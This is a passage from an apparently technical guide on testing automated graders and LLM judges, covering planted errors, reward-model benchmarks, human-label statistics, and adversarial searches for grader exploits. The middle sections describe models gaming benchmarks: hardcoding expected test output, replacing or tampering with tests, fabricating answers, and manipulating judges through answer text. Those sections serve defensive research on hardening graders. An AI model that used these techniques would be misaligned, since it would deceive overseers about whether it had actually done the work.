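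Finding one error in a whole research paper is harder still. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of cases. Sometimes it recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review.

Omissions are hard to detect because detecting them requires knowing what should have been there. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges caught most of the false findings planted in radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. Like a mutation score, an overall detection rate can hide such differences between types of error.

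Judges sometimes notice an error and pass the run anyway. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with hospital data, then read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. Clearer instructions about which errors must fail a run might fix such cases, but a judge that never found the contradiction needs more evidence or a better model.

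### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

There are public collections of good and bad examples for testing reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, covering conversation, reasoning and safety. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts, and its pairs include correct and buggy versions of the same program. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right on average.

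It's worth comparing a reward model with simple rules based on length, as well as with random guessing. RewardBench's designers tried to stop reward models from succeeding by preferring long answers, so on some pairs they made sure the better response was no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that this favored the opposite rule, and always choosing the shorter response was correct on 59.7% of those pairs.

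*RM-Bench* (2024) pairs responses that differ by a subtle error and varies their style separately, so the wrong answer is sometimes longer and better formatted than the right one. When style favoured the wrong answer, leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% accuracy, slightly below chance.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by giving most prompts one correct response and three wrong ones. The chance level is therefore 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and the method of producing and checking the wrong answers varies:

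- For *factuality*, some responses come from models told to make subtle mistakes, and two other models must agree on whether each response is accurate.
- For *precise instructions*, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checks whether each response obeys.
- For *mathematics*, the researchers check every example by hand.
- For *focus*, a model answers a slightly altered question, so its response misses the point of the original one.
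- For *safety*, people verify whether each response properly complies or refuses.
- For *ties*, a question has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. The format alone could explain part of the drop, because the correct response must be ranked above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that prefers the correct response in 90% of comparisons with each wrong one could score anywhere from 70% to 90% in the new format, depending on how much its mistakes overlap.

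The best model in the published results averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions, so someone choosing a reward model should check the score for the area they need. These scores don't measure whether training with the model gives good results.

### Errors that leave the conclusion true

All three faulty pasta answers still reach the right conclusion. A judge that checks only the conclusion will accept them, which is correct if only the conclusion matters. Before calling these answers bad, the tester has to decide whether the judge is meant to grade the reasoning.

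Ghafouri's study shows that a judge's ability to detect errors depends heavily on what it is shown. In some faulty runs, an agent ordered medication without first checking a laboratory result, but its final message was the same as in the correct run. The table gives the average results of six judges asked to look for errors step by step. Its middle column covers only errors that left the final message unchanged.

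| What the judges saw | Youden's index | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final message | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the replies from the records system | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

No judge, however capable, can distinguish two runs that look identical to it, so the first result was unavoidable. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help judges overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported values.

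Judges can also miss an obvious gap in reasoning. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution reaches its conclusion from two facts but omits the rule that connects them. The language-model judges accepted the step, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves, but a formal logic checker rejected it.

Rubrics that award points for separate steps can make this worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies a valid theorem to a badly defined graph, which makes the later steps meaningless. An ordinary judge still gave those steps credit, and its repeated grades were too similar for a majority vote to correct the mistake.

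### Planted errors and natural errors

A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used models to plant contradictions in 257 research papers. People who read 50 of the altered passages found that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next. A judge might notice the awkward join without working out what is wrong with the argument.

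Errors that each look natural can still be a poor sample of real mistakes, and asking people whether each one looks real won't reveal this. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. But more than two thirds of the model's bugs were faulty conditions or boundary errors, while the students' mistakes were more varied and harder to classify.

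One remedy is to plant the kinds of mistake that models make. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses and turned the defects it found into 201 instructions for planting errors. If a planted error barely lowers an answer's score, the system revises the rubric. On 703 separate tasks, the revised rubrics picked the better response 57.27% of the time, compared with 49.78% for the best competing method.

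### Errors from the judge's own model family

The studies of planted errors show little sign that judges are especially good or bad at recognising errors written by their own model family. GPT-4.1 planted the errors in the radiology reports and showed no particular bias as a judge. In Ghafouri's study, judges at first seemed more lenient towards agents from their own family, but the difference disappeared after accounting for the type of error. Those errors were planted using rules, so that result concerns the effect of who wrote the rest of the run.

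A judge that catches errors a model planted on purpose may still miss the model's natural errors. A model told to write something false will usually write a statement that it would also mark as false. Its natural errors are statements it produced as true, and a related judge is more likely to accept them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on ordinary benchmark questions, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

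A good test therefore needs errors that the answering model made without being told to. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) puts a false value in the source material and records which answers repeat it. Three judges then compare the answers with the original sources. The judges are also among the answering models, and each one grades every model's answers, so the tester can distinguish leniency towards a judge's own answers from general weakness at grading.

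Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges shared so many errors that together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

### Mistakes shared by the judge and the test's author

Planted errors test whether a judge applies the test author's standard, so a judge will pass if it applies the same wrong standard as the author. For example, an author who believes that a good medical answer always recommends seeing a doctor might delete that advice from an answer and label the result faulty. A judge that applies the same rule would give the edited answer a lower score, and both would be wrong whenever the advice was unnecessary.

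Even in mathematics, an answer assumed to be good can be wrong. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asks for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the attempted proofs zero, but nearly all the leading judges gave them 0.9 out of 1. If a tester took one of those proofs as a known-good answer and planted an error in it, a judge that preferred the original would get credit for a correct verdict, although both versions were wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to check both the question and the original answer.

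## Adversarial counterexamples

In an adversarial search, a person or a model looks for any wrong output that the grader will accept, using each verdict to plan the next attempt. By contrast, a tester who plants an error in a correct answer chooses the error without first checking how the grader responds.

Mutants stay close to the reference solution, but an attacker can submit anything. An attack rate is usually the share of tasks on which the attacker found at least one exploit, so it can't be compared directly with a mutation score. SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues, combines the two methods by using mutants that are plausible but wrong patches, meant to expose gaps in the tests.

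### Searching, confirming and repairing

A full search goes through five steps:

1. *Propose.* The attacker writes an output meant to pass without doing the task.
2. *Run.* The real grader scores it. If it fails, the attacker can use the result to try again.
3. *Confirm.* Someone other than the attacker checks that the accepted output is wrong.
4. *Repair.* A person or a model changes the grader so that it rejects the exploit.
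5. *Recheck.* The repaired grader must still accept the reference solution, and preferably other correct answers too.

The search then starts again on the repaired grader.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Once a separate judge confirms that this is a serious error, another model adds a criterion about the location, and the answer loses marks.

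Yang and colleagues found that rubrics improved more when repaired from confirmed exploits than from suspected weaknesses, which a model can list without writing any answers. Averaged over nine sets of examples, unrepaired rubrics preferred the better of two responses 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% for rubrics repaired from suspected weaknesses and 77.1% for those repaired from confirmed exploits. On one set of difficult conversations, repairs based on suspected weaknesses made the rubrics worse, probably because the new criteria penalised valid answers.

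### Attack rates on SWE-bench Verified

Rajan used a language model to attack the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Astropy and Django. Rajan gave the model the issue, the tests for the new behaviour and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it not to return that fix. The model wrote up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran the ones it had assigned fairly high confidence.

A script then compared the text of each patch that passed with the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments. If they differed, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a small program that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit if its result differed from the gold patch's on any input. One exploit handled every input of a certain type by returning the exact text that the test expects.

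| Attacker | Saw part of the gold patch | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | no | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so an attack rate depends on the attacker as much as on the grader. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. When the model could see part of the gold patch, it found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks. The tasks varied between runs, and 35 were exploited in at least one.

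The 32.0% figure best fits a model under training, which doesn't see the gold patch. It may still be too high for such a model, since the attacker saw the tests and an agent working on SWE-bench normally doesn't.

### Exploits that were the correct fix

Across the three runs, Sonnet 5.5 produced 91 patches that passed the tests without seeing the gold patch. Of these, 28 matched the gold patch except for trivial differences in the text. When the model could see part of the gold patch, only 6 of 141 matched it this closely.

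The attacker had instructions to pass the tests without solving the issue. But many fixes are only a line or two long, so the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix itself. An attacker that hasn't seen the fix doesn't know what to avoid. The attacker sometimes labelled its patch as the correct one, and it called one patch a "minimal true fix". Rajan adds that the model may have memorised some fixes.

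Counting every passing patch as an exploit would have raised the rate in this setting from 32% to 49%. For Sonnet 4, the rate would have risen from 22.4% to 28.6%, the figure that an earlier version of Rajan's paper reported. Comparing the text of two patches takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave this check out.

### Proving that an accepted answer is wrong

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the last column of the table counts only differences on inputs that the issue mentions. The true rate probably lies between the two columns, though the test inputs can miss some differences.

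*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which reviewers could confirm as incorrect only 28.6% of patches that differed from the reference solution. In the paper's own system, one model writes tests for requirements in the task description that a patch may have missed, and keeps only those the reference solution passes. A second model then decides whether the description asks for the tested behaviour, without using the reference to infer requirements. These two checks guard against tests that expect the wrong result and tests that merely require a patch to copy the reference.

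Prose can't be checked by running it, as code can, so the verdict depends more heavily on the grader. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searched for exploits of rubrics written by language models. Its tasks demand a kind of answer that the evidence doesn't support. One asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the prevention criterion, treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that no estimate was possible scored 36.

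Across 150 tasks, the attacker beat or matched the honest answer with an unsupported one on 8% to 26%, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. Qin and colleagues also took 45 harder tasks, kept the rubrics, attacks and scores the same, and changed only the model that confirmed whether the attacks were wrong. Claude Opus 5 confirmed exploits on 33.3% of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 75.6%. The other two models also confirmed all 15 exploits that Opus 5 confirmed, so 33.3% may be a reasonable lower estimate. However, all three models used the same written statement of what counts as honest and could share its mistakes.

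### Repairs that a judge approved

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for 11 tasks, eight of which had a real exploit to block. A language-model judge read each new test and decided whether it would block its target exploit. The judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but Rajan then ran the tests and found that only one was.

A repair must accept the gold patch and reject every confirmed exploit. The judge approved 24 pairings of a test with an exploit, and 19 of them could be checked conclusively by running the code. Five tests met both requirements. The other 14 failed on the gold patch, so adding them would have made the grader reject the correct solution.

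Discarding tests that fail on the gold patch removes that fault, which is common. Rajan's main run with this check had a defect rate of 61.9%. In that run, the judge reported five repaired tasks, and execution confirmed two. This doesn't fairly measure how much the check helps, because a file mix-up had pointed the test writer at the wrong exploits. With only eight tasks, the difference between one repair and two also means little.

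The judge was unnecessary here, since running a test on the two patches settles the question. In later audits, Rajan required every new test to pass on the reference and fail on the exploit. The audits produced such a test for all 23 exploitable tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro V2 and all nine in DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. So language models can write good repairs, provided that each one is run and kept only if it meets this requirement.

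### Flaws that affect a whole benchmark

Rajan's attacker looked for weak tests one task at a time. Other flaws are in the harness, where a single exploit can work on every task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool for finding these flaws. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark grades answers, look for known kinds of flaw, and write an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

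BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which fall into eight classes:

- *Poor isolation*: the model's work and the grader share an environment.
- *Exposed answers*: the model can reach the reference solution.
- *Unsafe execution*: the grader runs code or data that the model controls.
- *Judge manipulation*: text in the answer can influence a language-model judge.
- *Weak matching*: the grader looks for words that a wrong answer can also contain.
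- *Gaps in the logic*: the grader checks something easier than the task.
- *Misplaced trust*: the grader relies on results that the model's work can alter.
- *Excessive permissions*: the model has more access than the task requires.

On nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Poor isolation and misplaced trust were the most common causes, because exploiting them takes no knowledge of the individual tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how wrong a score can be.

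Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified, it found new exploits. The four that improved most already had better isolation and stricter handling of results, and three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all of them. If the model and the grader run in the same process, patches can block individual exploits but can't separate the two.

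### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

Many exploits depend on a particular task, and a better harness doesn't remove them. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published 3,632 such exploits from terminal benchmarks. Two later papers by an overlapping team report that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) and 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) were affected. Both papers give the same number of exploits, so the difference probably comes from how the tasks were counted, and the share of affected tasks is only roughly known.

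*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that automates grader repairs using three roles. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a repair only if the solver still passes. It ends when the hacker has failed three times in a row or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

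The researchers first applied the loop to KernelBench, where a model writes fast programs for graphics processors. To save time, they replaced the solver with a rerun of the reference solution. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution by the two models they tested. One repair had blocked a standard way of submitting such programs, which the tasks' instructions recommend. The reference solution doesn't use that method, so it kept passing. After the researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions, it relaxed the repairs. The grader then accepted 98% of one model's attempts and 92% of the other's, while still blocking every attack in the test set.

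On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop included a real solver. A stronger model's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a repair compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. This stopped attackers from faking a result but also rejected solutions that sensibly changed the calculation. Checking each repair against one successful attempt is evidently not enough.

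In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved both parts. They moved the grader into a separate container that receives only the files the task asks for. Each repaired grader had to pass a review, accept a collection of known correct solutions and allow a new attempt to succeed. GPT-5.6 Luna hardened the graders, and stronger models tested them. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as shares of individual attempts.

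| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the grader accounted for most of the protection against published exploits. The repairs then more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints, leaving the honest pass rate about two points below the original. When Zeng and colleagues dropped all three checks on repairs, the honest pass rate fell to 71.2%. The checks catch different faults. For example, one proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new one, which needed a file that the repaired grader no longer received.

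A model that could read the hardened grader's code still beat it in 63.1% of attempts, which suggests that the low success rate for attacks without hints depends partly on the attacker not knowing what the grader checks. Many benchmarks publish their grading code, so the 63.1% rate is the relevant one if a model might have seen that code in training or during the task.

After the repairs, Opus 5's attacks without hints succeeded 12.1% of the time if the weaker model had been able to read the code during hardening, and 25.8% if it had not. A weaker model can therefore prepare a grader for a stronger one, but both papers left out tasks that the weaker model couldn't solve, and those may be harder to defend.

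### What a failed search can rule out

A search that finds no exploit does not show that the grader is sound, because the search may have been too short. On one KernelBench task, a model that could read the grader's code interfered with the baseline program and twice got an enormous reported speed-up. No attacker tried this in 49 attempts without the code. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding an exploit, 49 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%. With 95% confidence, 49 failures rule out only a chance above about 6% per attempt. At a 1% chance per attempt, a model that makes 10,000 attempts during training would find an exploit about 100 times.

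Even that bound holds only for the same attacker under the same conditions. Testing SWE-bench Verified with Sonnet 4 alone would have found nothing on 38 of Rajan's 49 tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 broke many of those 38. Giving a weak attacker more attempts may not find the exploits that a stronger one would, because the weak attacker may never produce some of them.

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) measured how much of a response an attacker must control to make a grader confirm a security flaw that isn't there. A fixed rule failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the text, about six characters, and language-model judges failed at a median of 50%, about 157 characters. Both failed abruptly, so a test that stopped at 20% would make typical judges look safer than they are. A strengthened version of the rule did not fail at any level tested.

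A failed search for exploits also doesn't show whether a grader rejects correct answers. A grader that rejects everything has no exploits, and the KernelBench grader came close to this when it blocked every attack and every honest solution. An attack rate, like a mutation score, should therefore appear next to the share of correct answers the grader accepts.

Repairing the grader cannot prevent some exploits. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that its contents cannot be recovered. Inside the container, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion. The grader needs different evidence, as it does when an idle agent leaves the database in the correct state, and here getting that evidence requires redesigning the environment.

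### Exploits and ordinary mistakes

An attack rate measures how often an attacker can find an exploit, not how often ordinary passes are wrong. A model trying to solve the task may never look for the exploit, or may make different mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, Yao and colleagues checked 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol and judged 7.6% of them wrong. Rajan's stronger attacker had found an exploit on 57.8% of the tasks in its sample.

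DeepSWE shows that a grader with few known exploits can still pass many wrong patches. Rajan's attacker made two attempts per task, one without the tests and one with them, and found exploits on only 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Yet Yao and colleagues judged 43.5% of 2,848 ordinary passing patches on that benchmark to be wrong. Many of these patches overlook a case that the description implies, and an attacker looking for a shortcut has no reason to make that kind of mistake.

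The 43.5% figure is disputed. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies used different patches, but much of the disagreement seems to come from their different standards of proof. Of Rajan's patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the description, close to the share that Yao and colleagues rejected. Two models then independently classified 47 of those as wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the 12 as a lower bound. No person labelled any of these patches, so the true rate is very uncertain.

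Mutants don't represent ordinary mistakes well either. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, and its added tests caught only 9.9% of the patches that their audit had rejected. That audit may be too harsh, but the catch rate is probably low partly because SWE-ABS generates its tests before it is given any model's work. Estimating a grader's error rate on real outputs requires a sample of those outputs.

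### Repairs that fit only the known exploits

A repaired grader will usually reject the exploits that led to the repair, so testing it on those exploits shows little about how it will handle new ones. In Zeng and colleagues' results, published exploits worked against the separated grader 18.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% for attacks that Opus 5 devised itself. A tester who tried only the published exploits would have thought the grader safer than it was.

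Searching again after each repair works better than collecting exploits first and fixing them together. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches, using the same checks on repairs in both. After a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attempts without hints, compared with 12.1% after repeated rounds. In an Astropy task, the hacker first replaced the tests, then tampered with a function they relied on, and later made up answers for the cases the tests checked. Each attack became necessary only after a repair had blocked an easier one.

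Even a large manual repair can leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each without the tests and one with them. The model found exploits on 23 tasks. One was a table of the 16 queries in the tests, submitted in place of a working query rewriter. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks could not determine whether it was correct.

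## Held-out human labels

Held-out human labels show how often a grader is wrong about ordinary outputs, as opposed to mutants, planted errors and exploits, which are made to test it.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

A good study goes through five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the grader will face in use.
2. Write down what counts as a good output, including how to treat borderline cases.
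3. Have people label each output without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name.
4. Have a second person label some of the same outputs, to measure how often people disagree.
5. Compare the labels with the verdicts, and report sensitivity and specificity separately.

The sample has to match the material the grader will judge, because error rates vary with the material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses. A grader then decided whether each suggested title was in the catalogue or invented. The best grader, a language-model judge, disagreed with the human labels on 2.3% of the films, 7.5% of the businesses and 21.8% of the toys, so a sample of films alone would have greatly understated its error rate on toys.

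Ravikumar's study also shows how a labelling form can hide a grader's mistakes. In the first round, the labeller chose from catalogue entries that the matcher under test had retrieved. The labeller couldn't see a correct entry if the matcher had missed it, so the matcher appeared to miss nothing on the catalogue where it erred most. Ravikumar discarded those labels and retrieved the entries another way. The new form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have influenced the labeller. Relabelling 59 items with the verdict hidden gave the same label 94.9% of the time, but some of the entries on the form had also changed, so this doesn't rule out that the verdict had an influence.

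Labels described as human sometimes come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so a grader's agreement with the full set of labels is mostly agreement with that model.

Labeling only the outputs that a grader accepted doesn't provide enough information to calculate its specificity. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 outputs are good, and that the grader accepts 36 of these and 12 of the 60 bad ones. The 12 false acceptances are 12% of all outputs, 20% of the bad outputs and 25% of the accepted outputs. Someone who labels only the accepted outputs learns that 25% of them are bad, but doesn't learn how many bad outputs the grader rejected.

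A tester can label a larger share of some groups of answers than others, then correct for this by weighting the results. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a study of compressed language models for finance, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had two language-model judges grade the same 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing the verdicts. After weighting each group by its share of the 3,000 answers, the researchers found that their chosen judge, a DeepSeek model, matched the human label 91.4% of the time.

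Labelling only the answers on which the two judges disagreed would have missed most of the DeepSeek judge's errors. The published figures imply that both judges were wrong on about 5% of all answers, and that the DeepSeek judge alone was wrong on about 3%.

Reading the grader's errors usually suggests ways to improve its instructions. After such a change, the labels that prompted it no longer give a fair error rate, because the instructions have been fitted to them. The simplest remedy is to split the labels at random at the start, tune the instructions on one part, and use the other only once, for the final figures.

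### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Testers often report *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which the grader and the person give the same verdict. If most outputs are good, a grader that misses almost all the bad ones can still have high raw agreement, as in this example.

| | Person says good | Person says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
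| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The grader matches the person's labels on 90 of the 100 outputs, but it accepts eight of the ten bad ones. Its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 20%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the person and the grader would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The person calls 90% of the outputs good and the grader accepts 96%, so both would approve 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% by chance. Both would reject 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.8%. With observed agreement of 0.900, kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

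A grader that accepted everything would also have 90% raw agreement in this example, but its kappa would be 0. Ravikumar included such a grader for comparison. Its F1 score was 0.782, higher than that of a real matcher with a kappa of 0.51, so choosing by F1 would have favoured the grader that accepted everything.

Kappa also has a weakness, because its value depends on how common bad outputs are. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs are bad. If only 5% are bad, its kappa is 0.43, although it still agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Two kappas are therefore comparable only if the samples have a similar share of bad outputs. For a single number, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is Youden's index on a different scale.

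### How many labels are enough

Suppose the grader makes no errors on *n* labelled examples. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a grader makes no errors on *n* examples, the 95% upper bound on its error rate, *p*, is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 10% after 30 examples with no errors, and about 1% after 300.

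For false acceptances, *n* counts only the bad outputs. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 300 outputs contains about 15 bad ones. A grader that rejects all 15 could still have a false acceptance rate of nearly 20%.

The rule also assumes the examples are independent. Ten attempts at one task often contain the same mistake, so 300 outputs from 30 tasks provide less information about the grader than one output from each of 300 tasks.

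### Correcting a score

A tester can also use the labels to correct a benchmark score. Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides of the formula for the observed pass rate, then dividing by its slope, gives the true rate *t*:

*t* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the observed pass rate is 48%, the corrected pass rate is (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.7, or 40%.

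The corrected score is less certain than it looks, because both error rates are themselves estimates. In a paper first released in November 2025, Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Write *p* for the observed rate on *n* outputs, *s* for the sensitivity measured on *m₁* good outputs, and *c* for the specificity measured on *m₀* bad ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

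√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m₀* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m₁* ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate. Suppose the 48% comes from 1,000 outputs and the error rates from 100 good and 100 bad ones. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the interval runs from about 31% to 48%. The uncorrected score's interval is much narrower, from 45% to 51%, and excludes the true rate of 40%.

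In this example, uncertainty about the specificity matters most, because most of the outputs are bad and the grader is less reliable on them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten outputs of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. The best split here is about twice as many bad outputs as good ones. Narrowing the interval to ten points takes about 400 labels with this split, compared with at least 450 with an even split.

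If people labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and found 40% of them good, the interval from those labels alone would run from 33% to 47%. This is slightly narrower than the interval from 1,000 grader verdicts and the same number of labels, because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates.

*Prediction-powered inference* also uses the labels as direct evidence of the pass rate. In this example, that could narrow the interval to about 35% to 45%, given unlimited verdicts. But Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the mix of outputs in the labelled sample differs from the mix in the test. Their correction stays unbiased as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both, in which case the tester can also reuse the labels for other models.

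A judge's error rates often vary. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others, and it allows for separate error rates for each part. If one model's mistakes are more plausible than another's, each model needs its own human labels.

### Corrected rates below zero

Ravikumar applied the same correction to the rate of invented titles. On the film catalogue, the judge had marked between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommendations as invented. After the correction, three of the four rates were negative.

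The labelled sample contained 43 films, only three of them invented. Ravikumar's figures imply that the judge flagged all three but also flagged one of the 40 real films, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the models had reported rates below 2.5%, so subtracting the expected false alarms made those rates negative.

The three invented films are also far too few to estimate how often the judge misses one. With no misses in three examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 63%. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for samples this small.) Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result. Lee and colleagues cut off any part of an interval below 0 or above 1. This is reasonable, but a tester should also report it, because it is a sign that the labels are too few or don't match the test.

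### How few labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of its answers. The judge is most useful if it never accepts a wrong answer, so that all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Out of 100 answers, it then accepts 80, all correct, and rejects 20, of which ten are correct, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

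The variance, which determines how many randomly chosen answers people must label, falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. An estimate that required 1,000 labels now requires about 556, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge instead makes equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections, the estimate requires about 800 labels.

The theorem matters most for the newest models, which are often at least as good as any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found smaller savings in human labels in practice than the limit allows. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model can save more.

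### When experts disagree

For the medical benchmark HealthBench, OpenAI compared its rubric grader's judgments of whether an answer met a given criterion with those of physicians. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Guessing scores about 0.5. The grader scored between 0.572 and 0.706 against physicians, and physicians scored between 0.569 and 0.730 against each other.

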